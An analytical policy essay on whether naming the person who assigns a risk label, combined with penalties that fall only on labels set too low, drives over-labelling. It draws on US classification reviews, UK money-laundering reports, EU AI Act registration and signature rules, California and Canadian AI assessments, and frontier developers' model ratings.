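New York's façade inspectors admitted choosing higher labels than they thought some walls deserved, but owners who wanted cheaper repairs pushed other inspectors to choose lower ones. American officials who mark documents as secret face less pressure to choose a lower label, since needless secrecy mostly harms people who never see the document. In British banks, the person who decides whether to report a suspicious customer can go to prison for failing to report, but not for honestly reporting someone innocent. The secrecy and banking systems both identify the person who chooses the label, and that person has more to fear from a label that is too low than from one that is too high.

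### Who decides that a document is secret

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of secrecy for American government information. Information is "Confidential" if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, "Secret" if that damage could be serious, and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave.

Original classification is the first decision to make a piece of information secret. Only officials with specific authority may make it, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. People who later quote or summarise that information, or who follow a guide listing what belongs at each level, are doing derivative classification. They carry the existing label over to a new document and need no special authority.

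Nearly all secrecy labels are derivative, meaning they are copied from an earlier decision. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the last government-wide counts, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. With more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, most of the people named on secret documents are applying somebody else's judgment. An employee who copied a new AI product's risk level from an older product's file would be doing much the same.

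The order requires both kinds of classifier to identify themselves on the document, by name and position or by a personal identifier such as a staff number. Original classifiers must also give a short reason, and derivative classifiers who draw on several sources must list them. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and those who doubt which level applies must choose the lower one.

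The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the secrecy system for the president, reported that the order was still in force in August 2025 (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). Harper wrote in September 2026 that executive orders still governed nearly all of the system, with nuclear weapons information the main exception.

### What inspectors found in the documents

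The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs, to review how well their agencies classified information. CIGIE, the council that coordinates these watchdogs, brought together reviews of 13 agencies from 2013 and 2016 in its *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts Under the Evaluation of the Implementation* (2019). The reviewers examined 3,797 documents and e-mails. Five of the reviews include a figure for overclassification, and four of those also include one for marking errors.

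| Agency and year of review | Documents | Errors in marking, or errors of any kind | Overclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 | 70% | 23 (about 10%), including other wrong levels |
| State, 2013 | 34 | Not reported | 1 (3%) |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | 16 (76%) | None |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 | 153 (66%) | At most 17 (7%) |
| Transportation, 2016 | 70 | 47 (67%) | About 7.5% in one part of the department and 3.5% in another |

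Energy's 17 documents had what the reviewers called major errors, which included overclassification and wrong instructions on when to declassify. The development agency's clean result comes from a sample of only 21 documents. If 10% of the agency's documents had been overclassified, a random sample of that size would still have contained no overclassified documents about 11% of the time.

Most of the errors were therefore in the paperwork. People left out a paragraph's label, cited an order that was no longer in force, or failed to say who had classified the document. At the Treasury, 97 of 108 sampled decisions contained at least one such error. In 2013, 27 of the health department's 30 documents met every requirement.

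More recent inspections had similar results. In the 2024 financial year, the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common was a missing list of sources. The office also checks for overclassification but did not report a separate rate for it.

The reviewers sampled only documents that already had a secrecy label, so the overclassification percentages are shares of high labels that were wrong, not false-alarm rates. The sample therefore excluded documents wrongly left unclassified. Energy's reviewers found no underclassified documents in 2016, but they could only have found classified documents whose secrecy level was too low.

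The reviewers also had trouble judging whether a label was deserved. At the Transportation Department, they lacked the security clearances to see the sources behind 33 of 49 documents, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. They found no misclassification in the other 16. Even with full access, a reviewer who compares a derivative label with its source learns only whether someone copied the label properly, and the source itself may never have needed to be secret.

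The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against excessive secrecy, made this criticism at the time. It complained in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that the Defense review had looked at how officials classified documents instead of whether the documents should be secret, and that overclassification had no generally accepted definition. The group also wrote that a similar review at the agency that runs American spy satellites did not account for the possibility that an agency could follow every rule and still classify too much. The true rates could therefore be well above those in the table.

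An audit of AI classifications could have the same weakness. Suppose an auditor checks that the hiring-software company's form names a signer, cites an exemption and has no blank fields. The form could pass even though recruiters use the tool in a way that makes it high-risk, or fail for a missing date even if its risk level is correct.

### Why officials choose the higher label

Some Justice Department officials told the inspector general that if they had any doubt, they would "err on the side of caution" and probably classify information to avoid releasing a secret by accident. They were not very worried about classifying too much, and some pointed out that doing so had no consequences. The order tells them not to classify when the doubt is significant, but they evidently gave that instruction less weight than the risk of a leak.

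None of the 13 inspectors general reported, in either 2013 or 2016, that an agency had punished anyone for a bad classification decision, whether the label was too high or too low. The rules allow penalties for both errors, and an official who classifies information improperly can be reprimanded, lose pay or lose the authority to classify. The risks are unequal because people who fail to protect secrets can face criminal charges after a leak, while no one is prosecuted merely for keeping harmless information secret.

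Software defaults, as well as fear of leaks, contributed to overclassification. The Energy Department's secure e-mail system automatically gave every message the highest label the system allowed, regardless of content. Defense Department users could accept an e-mail tool's default label without considering the content, and every e-mail in the 2013 sample had an error in its marking or level. A company whose AI risk form defaulted to "high-risk" could likewise get many high labels from signers who were neither careful nor afraid.

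Writers also overclassify documents by copying labels from earlier ones. The State Department's one overclassified document was a telegram that contained nothing secret. Its author, who had not taken the mandatory training, had copied the label from an earlier telegram. The Transportation reviewers noted that a paragraph mixing information from several levels must carry the highest of them, so a later writer who takes only a harmless sentence from it may copy the high label too. They did not find a case of this. In an AI company, a dashboard that was once part of a hiring platform could keep the platform's high-risk label even after the company began selling it separately.

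Lack of knowledge is another explanation for overclassification. GAO's *Classified Information*, a report by Congress's audit office, blamed poor training and criteria that gave too little guidance. It put the share of questionably classified documents at 12.5% in 1992, long before the present order. The Defense Department's figure in 2013 was close, at 10%, but the reviewers, agencies and definitions differed, so comparing the two does not reliably show the effect of the order's naming rules.

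### Rewards and challenges

The 2010 Act lets agencies pay cash awards to employees who classify accurately or who challenge a label they believe is wrong. Such awards would give employees a reason to object to a high label. No inspector general found an agency that had paid one, and the agriculture department said it relied on training instead. There is thus no trial showing whether rewards reduce overclassification.

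Agencies made it easier to challenge labels. In 2013, only 37.5% of the Defense Department's classification guides included instructions for challenging a label. By 2016, 103 of 109 (94%) did. When the department's inspector general surveyed 1,988 classifiers, 83% knew that policy encouraged challenges, and 135 (about 7%) said they had made one, formally or informally. CIGIE does not report how many challenges succeeded or whether the department classified less as a result. Over the same period, the share of Defense documents with at least one error fell from 70% to 63%, which the inspector general attributed to better policy, training and marking software.

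Few challenges reach the government's appeals panel. In the 2024 financial year, it decided one, which came from an employee with access to the information. The panel upheld the National Security Agency's label but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret.

The same panel also hears appeals from people seeking the release of old government documents, and they do better. Of 33 documents it considered that year, it released 20 in full and 6 in part. This does not prove that the original labels were wrong. The appellants chose the documents, and some dated from 1961, so information that was once dangerous may have become harmless.

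Harper proposes fining senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and paying employees who successfully challenge a label. These are still proposals. The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the government on releasing secrets, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still lists overclassification among the problems the board is working on.

### Reports of suspected money laundering

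British banks, law firms and other regulated businesses appoint a nominated officer to receive their employees' suspicions about money laundering. The officer decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, officers must report as soon as practicable if they know or suspect that a customer is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect it. Failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. An officer who honestly reports an innocent customer commits no comparable offence.

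Some reports also protect the people who make them. If a bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it can ask the agency for consent to go ahead. Consent gives the bank and its staff a defence if the money turns out to be criminal. An officer who is unsure therefore has two reasons to report, and a mistaken report mainly harms the customer whose payment is held up.

The agency received about 2,000 reports each working day around 2019, or roughly half a million a year, according to 6KBW's *Suspicious activity reports*, a barristers' commentary. About 100 a day were consent requests, and 25 people were assigned to process them. The agency said that requests were still rising and that it could not sustain the system in that form.

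In 2017 the Home Office asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the reporting system. For the Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019), researchers read a sample of reports and judged whether each one showed suspicion in the legal sense. That test is easy to meet, because a court ruling quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports*, a law-firm summary, defines suspicion as a possibility that is "more than fanciful". Even so, 15% of the sampled consent requests did not meet it.

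Mayer Brown's *UK Money Laundering and the Future of SARs* (2019), another law-firm commentary, reports that this would amount to 4,121 unnecessary reports between October 2015 and March 2017. If 4,121 is 15% of the total, the total was about 27,500. The agency received far more reports than that in those 18 months, so the estimate must cover only consent requests, which made up about one in twenty reports. Officers may have behaved differently when filing other reports, which gave them no defence.

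The 15% also does not measure how many reports were about innocent people, because a customer may be laundering money even if the officer's explanation is too thin to show it, and a well-founded suspicion may be wrong. The sample did not include customers whom officers decided not to report, so it cannot show how many launderers they missed.

Many reports that met the legal test still had little basis. Simmons & Simmons and Ropes & Gray's *Anti-money laundering* (2019) give slightly different figures, but both suggest that only about half of the reports contained an objective ground for suspicion. The law does not require one, and Ropes & Gray describe a widespread belief that large numbers of reports are purely defensive. In Takáts's model, fines above a certain level make a bank report everything. British officers had not gone that far, since they had at least some suspicion in most of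 the sampled cases, but the low legal test makes it hard to tell whether a report was filed defensively or out of duty.

Fear of prosecution was again only part of the explanation. Mayer Brown also mention confusion about what the law requires. In *Law Commission misses generational opportunity to improve the law on suspicion*, the barrister Jonathan Fisher blames Parliament for never defining the threshold clearly, and the courts for making it less clear. The range of crimes covered is also very wide. Legal Futures' *Law Commission rejects lawyers’ plea to narrow AML reporting* describes solicitors' complaints that they had to report matters such as planning breaches found in large commercial deals. An officer with no fear of prison would still have to file such reports to obey the law. Nobody has estimated how many poor reports each cause produces.

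The Law Commission left the test of suspicion unchanged. Its 19 recommendations included a standard report form, official guidance, and an advisory board to measure how well the system worked. It also wanted to let banks set aside the suspected sum instead of freezing the whole account. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 later created an exemption along these lines, and the government responded to all the recommendations in the Home Office's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024).

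Setting aside only the suspected sum reduces the harm a false alarm does to a customer, but it gives the officer no new reason to avoid false alarms. A better form and clearer guidance might reduce reports that come from confusion. No known study has repeated the Law Commission's exercise to see whether fewer reports now fall below the test.

### Separating the name from the penalty

These records show that naming the classifier does not prevent overclassification when only classifying too low has serious consequences, but they don't show that naming causes it. To separate the effect of naming from that of unequal penalties, researchers would need some officials who classify anonymously under the same penalties and others who are named but penalized equally for both errors, and neither system has had such groups.

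The secrecy reviews accidentally came close to comparing signed and unsigned labels, because many documents did not properly name their classifier. About half of the Defense Department's 2013 sample had problems in the block of text where the classifier's identity and reasons should appear. A Justice Department audit found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, and Courthouse News lists the "Classified by" line among the faulty fields. The State Department's marking software did not let classifiers enter their names and positions. Missing names also weaken the order's remedy, since a reader who doubts a label may not know whom to ask.

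Reviewers could have compared overclassification on documents with and without names, but none reported doing so. The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because someone who forgets to enter a name may also be careless about the level. Named documents could then look better even if naming had no effect. The State Department's software would have allowed a fairer test, because it removed the names of careful and careless people alike. Only 54% of the department's units used it, so they could have been compared with the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

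There are hints that the penalty matters more than the name. The Justice Department officials who preferred to classify when in doubt cited leaks and the lack of consequences, not having their names on the document. Takáts thought American banks' reporting fitted his model, in which the fine falls on the bank and no individual signs anything. If he was right, one-sided penalties can produce too many warnings without a named person. Adding a name might worsen the problem by concentrating the fear on one person, or it might make that person read more carefully, but we can't tell which from either record.

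How far this applies to AI depends on who signs. The AI Act's fines for misclassification also apply only to labels that are too low, but a high-risk label would make it harder for the head of product at the hiring-software company to meet her sales targets. A compliance officer with no sales targets is in much the same position as a bank's nominated officer. The company could expect more unnecessary high-risk labels from a compliance officer than from the head of product, unless someone also checked those labels and the officer had to answer for the ones that were too high.

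## AI classification rules in force: who signs, and what the records show

The EU's AI Act requires a signature for a high-risk system but not for the decision that a system is exempt. California makes officials sign every risk level they give a generative AI tool, while its separate inventory of high-risk systems relies on survey answers. The largest AI developers rate their own models under rules they wrote. These arrangements are recent, and only California's inventory has produced records with much information about errors.

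### The European signature belongs to the high-risk label

Under Article 47 of the AI Act, a provider must draw up a signed declaration of conformity for each high-risk system. Annex V lists its contents, including the signer's name and function, the place and date, and on whose behalf the person signed. The signer declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration contains no separate statement that "high-risk" is the right classification, although a company would have no reason to sign a declaration for a system it considered exempt. The provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", so the signer signs for the company.

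An exempt product such as the job-description tool needs only a written assessment and a database entry. The text of Article 6 published by the European Commission does not require any named person to write, approve or sign that assessment.

The database entry has also become shorter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, deleted two of the nine items that a provider had to enter for an exempted system. One was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the other was the list of member states where the system was on sale. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, seven items remain:

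- the provider's name and contact details
- the same details for anyone who submits the entry on the provider's behalf
- the same details for the provider's authorised representative, if it has one
- the system's trade name
- its intended purpose
- the exemption condition the provider relies on
- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled

The closest thing to a named individual is the person who submits the entry for the provider. That person could be an outside consultant who typed in what the company supplied and does not attest to anything.

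A company can therefore reach three conclusions about a product, and each leaves a different trail.

| The company's conclusion | Written reasons for the level | Database entry | Named signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has no listed use | Not required | None | None |
| It has a listed use but is exempt | Required, and shown to authorities on request | Yes, with the exemption condition but no reasons | None |
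| It is high-risk because of a listed use | No separate assessment required | Yes, with a copy of the signed declaration | Yes |

Errors in the first row are the hardest to find, because the company registers nothing. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this route: if a product is sold as suitable for almost any purpose, they treat it as covering the high-risk uses too. An authority would still have to find the product some other way, such as through a complaint or an advertisement.

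In the second row, an outsider can compare the stated purpose with the exemption condition. An entry that claimed the narrow procedural task exemption for a tool that "ranks applicants" would look wrong immediately. An entry for a tool that "drafts job descriptions from qualifications supplied by recruiters" would look right, and would still look right if the tool began choosing the qualifications and the company didn't update the entry. A summary of the grounds for the exemption might have given readers more to check. EU lawmakers removed it to reduce costs, though they called registration itself "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

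### Whether a one-sided signature favours the unsigned label

Suppose the head of product chooses the risk level and would also have to sign the declaration. In the earlier incentive model, she lost one unit for a high-risk label and eight for a discovered miss. With a 25% chance of discovery, she missed 114 of 200 high-risk systems and raised 38 false alarms. If the worry and checking involved in signing added 0.2 units to her loss from a high-risk label, she would miss 134 systems and raise 21 false alarms. She would never choose "high" if the chance of discovery were below 15%, up from 12.5% without the signature.

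If she also had to sign for exemptions, and doing so placed the same burden on her, the 0.2 units would apply to both labels and she would return to 114 misses and 38 false alarms. A second signature could remove the bias without making her any better at distinguishing the two kinds of system.

The bias may be small in practice. The high-risk label already requires months of documentation and testing, and a signature adds little to that work. The person who signs the declaration may also have had no part in the classification, which comes much earlier. For example, the head of product might classify the system a year before a quality manager signs. No known study has measured the effect, so the argument for it rests on the model.

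The unsigned label also carries risks for the company. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system, and it can use the database to choose which systems to check. If it finds the system high-risk, it sets a deadline for compliance. The article provides for fines if the provider misses that deadline or chose the lower level "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements.

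Chapter XII of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, the July amendments change the maximum to the lower of the two. If the hiring-software company is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine is €3 million instead of €15 million.

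A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time faces neither of the fines in Article 80. It may still be fined under other rules, because a wrongly exempted system will usually have breached other duties that carry their own fines. The circumvention rule depends on the company's purpose, so a company that never asked how recruiters use the scores may look as innocent as one that asked and was misled. The incentive models suggested excusing signers who had read the file carefully, but a test of purpose can also excuse people who avoided reading it. A signed record of the questions asked and the answers given would help an authority tell the two companies apart.

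When the authorities name someone publicly, it will normally be a company. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act against some of the largest developers, supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both. The July amendments require the office to publish its non-compliance decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties. They also let it fine a company for giving misleading answers to its requests, even if no individual signed those answers.

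### Why Europe has no results yet

The classification rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to sign a declaration is in a different part of the Act, which lawmakers did not postpone, so the published text of *Article 47* still has the date 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The first compulsory declarations should therefore come when those rules take effect.

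Many products will stay out of the records even then. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the hiring-software company sells its ranking tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged tool in 2029 without a declaration. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

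A before-and-after study of the European signature would have two problems. The early entries will come mostly from new or redesigned products, which may be easier or harder to classify than older ones. The signature will also begin at the same time as the high-risk duties, so comparing 2027 with 2028 will not separate their effects.

The July amendments also changed the correct classification of some systems. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component", the term that had confused practitioners in earlier tests, because they thought the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers also moved most machinery out of the Act's direct scope and into the EU's separate machinery law. If the old wording did lead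 to unnecessary high-risk labels, unclear law was the cause, and it could have had this effect even if signers were not afraid.

### California's form: a signature for every level

California state agencies must complete a risk assessment whenever they buy, renew or build a generative AI tool. The same applies to free tools if staff enter state data into them. Agencies use the California Department of Technology's form, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The chief information officer, who runs the agency's technology, completes most of it, and the information security officer rates how much damage a security breach could do.

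The tool's risk level is the highest of three ratings, which cover the possible damage, the type of data and the use. For example, a tool that processes confidential data is rated high even if a breach would do little damage and the use is moderately risky.

Both officers must sign the first part of the form, whatever the risk level. By signing, each confirms that the organisation "certifies the intended GenAI use case, its risk level" and its duty to follow the state's security and privacy policies. This is closer to personal sign-off on a classification than anything in the EU's rules, although the officers confirm the organisation's certification rather than certify the level themselves. The signature block lists no penalty for getting the level wrong.

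A moderate or high rating requires a second part, with 20 mandatory safeguards to tick and a dozen questions about transparency, human oversight and fairness. The agency-level information officer and security officer must then sign too. A low rating needs two signatures and a high one needs four, so the high rating again takes more work.

The state has one check against ratings that are too low. Organisations must submit every assessment to the California Department of Technology, whatever the risk level, and the department reserves the right to audit "Low" ratings that raise concerns. The form includes no similar provision for auditing unnecessarily high ratings. Completed forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many ratings are too low or too high.

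A signer's caution affects the rating less under the scale than under the AI Act. A grammar checker is normally low-risk, but it becomes high-risk if staff paste personnel letters into it, because the letters contain personal data. A nervous signer and a relaxed one should give it the same rating if both know what staff will paste.

Signers have more discretion when the risk level depends on a human check. A tool that supports decisions using non-confidential data is moderate-risk if no qualified expert verifies its output against the original data, but can be low-risk if one does. A signer can therefore lower the rating by promising a check that hasn't happened yet. If the expert later approves the output without checking it, the rating is wrong even though the signer believed it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring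 human involvement.

The order of the questions could also hide some errors. The question of whether the tool's output makes decisions about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice appears only in the second part of the form. Officers who rate a tool "Low" never reach it. An officer rating a tool that ranks job applicants would reach it anyway, because the tool processes personal data. An officer might not reach it for a tool that helps officials set the entry rules for a housing programme, using only public statistics and an expert's check. Moving the question to the first page would take little work and would give every signer a specific fact to confirm.

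### California's inventory: none, then six

The state inventories high-risk automated decision systems separately, under a law passed in 2023. The inventory covers scoring and recommendation systems whether or not they use generative AI. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, including those that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Each agency's information officers, or their equivalents, decide what to report. Accounts of the process describe surveys and emails but mention no signed certification of the answers.

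The California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies for its first annual report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), and received answers from 198, or 197 according to another passage. None reported a high-risk system. A year later, the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* listed six in use, one in development and one discontinued trial.

| System | Agency | What it helps to decide |
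|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prisons | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner needs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prisons | Priority for education and training, and how closely to supervise a parolee |
| Parole violation system | Prisons | Sanctions for breaking parole, and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State university | Whether a student cheated in an online exam |
| Turnitin's AI detector | State university | Whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
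| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment department | Whether to ask a benefit claimant for more information |

Several of these systems were not new. The California State Auditor discussed the prisons' use of COMPAS and the static risk assessment in a 2019 report. The static risk assessment uses a person's age, sex and criminal record to predict how likely they are to be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People with the top score cannot enter the community re-entry programmes, so the system very likely had a significant effect in 2024.

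The prison department answered the first survey, which included the legal definition. So the first inventory seems to have missed at least two high-risk systems already in use. Neither report explains why the answers changed. The officers may have read the definition narrowly, or may not have thought of an old scoring tool as an automated decision system. Having to sign might have prompted the officers to search more carefully, but it would not have corrected a misreading they were confident about.

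The second survey had better checks, but only for over-reporting. The California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies, excused seven and received answers from 175. It then interviewed the ten agencies that had reported at least one high-risk system, asking whether the relevant features were switched on, who was affected, and how people used the output. Six of the ten withdrew their reports. The department describes no such interviews with the other 165.

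These interviews could reveal overclassification but not underclassification. Every system still on the list has passed a second review, so the list may contain few false alarms. Its miss rate is unknown, and the first year's result gives good reason to suspect that some agencies that reported nothing had systems that belonged on the list.

The six agencies withdrew seven systems. If all eight systems that stayed on the list were in the original answers, agencies first reported 15, nearly half of them by mistake, by the department's reading. The seven included two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity service, a tool for analyzing proposed laws and a science museum's camera system whose automated features were switched off. Nobody had signed for these labels, and the reports mention no penalty for omitting a system, so fear of liability probably doesn't explain the over-reporting. The agencies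 said they withdrew the systems after looking at the definition again.

Some of the corrections may be wrong. Most of the agencies gave nearly the same reason, that the system had no material effect on a natural person and produced no simplified output that assists or replaces a human decision. This reason is plausible for the camera system. An outsider has less information to judge it for the rehabilitation department's tool for analysing and modelling case services, which the department said used only compilations of data. The state's technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals, but it had also advised some of the agencies, so its agreement is not an independent check.

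The law's scope is also uncertain. The technology department writes that the six areas named in the law leave out others, such as tax, where a system could affect people. Yet the inventory includes a system for unemployment benefits and a tool that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and neither fits neatly into the six areas. An information officer at a tax agency could read this as a reason to report a system or to leave it out.

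The packaging tool is also the only system in the inventory whose entry mentions a generative AI risk assessment. The signed forms and the unsigned inventory overlap so little that comparing them would mostly compare different kinds of software. The state could run a fairer test within the inventory by asking a random half of the information officers to sign a specific statement, such as "No system in this department gives individuals a score that staff use in decisions about them". It could then interview a random sample from both halves, including officers who reported nothing.

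### Federal agencies and Canada

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for how federal agencies manage "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Each agency classifies its own uses, under governance that its chief AI officer oversees. That officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular use, but only with a written determination. The memorandum also lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. An official who wants the lower label for one of those uses has to explain why the presumption is wrong, whereas the EU's signature requirement places the burden on the opposite side.

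Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) gives the signer less room to choose. Officials answer a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and a formula turns their answers into one of four impact levels. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone the head of the department names, is responsible for completing the assessment and publishing the results. Before it can operate, a level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

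Safeguards can lower a project's level, because the formula takes 15% off the impact score if the project earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk. A project with a score of 55% would be at level III, which starts just above 50%. The deduction lowers its score to 46.75%, which puts it at level II, where it no longer needs the senior official's approval. The people who fill in the questionnaire therefore have a reason to rate their safeguards generously when a score is close to a threshold.

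The directive requires outside experts to review systems at level II and above, and the department must publish the review or a summary. The experts assess the system as a whole and do not rescore the questionnaire without seeing the original score. Level I systems do not need a review, so a team that scored its project too low could avoid the people most likely to notice the error. Publication helps a little, because an outsider who knows the programme can compare the answers with what the programme does.

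### Frontier developers rate their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models classify them by how much harm they could help someone do, for example with biological weapons or cyber-attacks. A higher rating triggers stronger safeguards. Under the policy Anthropic applied in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision for its Claude models. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

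In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. OpenAI also took a precaution when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026. In both cases, it did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

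The companies' rules explain these ratings more simply than defensive labeling by named executives, which critics of sign-off might suspect. Under Anthropic's policy, the two officers had to decide whether staff had shown that a model was *unlikely* to have reached the dangerous level, so doubt led to the higher rating whoever was deciding. A miss could also contribute to mass deaths, which makes the public's ratio *r* very large, so a signer can rationally choose "high" on weak evidence. Nobody can check whether the ratings were accurate, because there is no established answer to what a model could help a determined attacker do.

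Both companies also released their models with extra safeguards despite the high ratings, so the executives did not have to choose between a cautious label and a launch. The head of product at the hiring-software company might be more willing to select "high-risk" if she could still ship the ranking tool the same week.

Outside tests can provide some evidence of whether a rating is accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on tasks such as breaking into simulated company networks. If a developer gives a model a high rating for cybersecurity and the model then succeeds at such a task, the result supports the rating, although a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real company's.

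As with California's interviews, outside testers who check only systems already labelled dangerous cannot find a dangerous one with a low label. To find one, they would need access to models that developers have rated below the threshold.

### The perjury clause California dropped

California came close to requiring personal sign-off for such models. An early version of Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024, would have exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it determined that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer would have had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. This was the bill's strictest sign-off requirement, and it applied to the lower-risk classification, for which the AI Act requires no signature. The bill also protected developers who made a good-faith error and reported it promptly.

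Lawmakers later removed that exemption, but a senior officer would still have had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying with the bill. AI companies and investors objected that developers could face prison over uncertain predictions. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest misjudgment would not have been a crime, but a nervous officer might still have feared that a prosecutor would mistake one for a lie. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. The final bill still required a signed statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury.

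Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no developer signed under either version. SB 53, which California passed a year later, forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The company pays any civil penalties.
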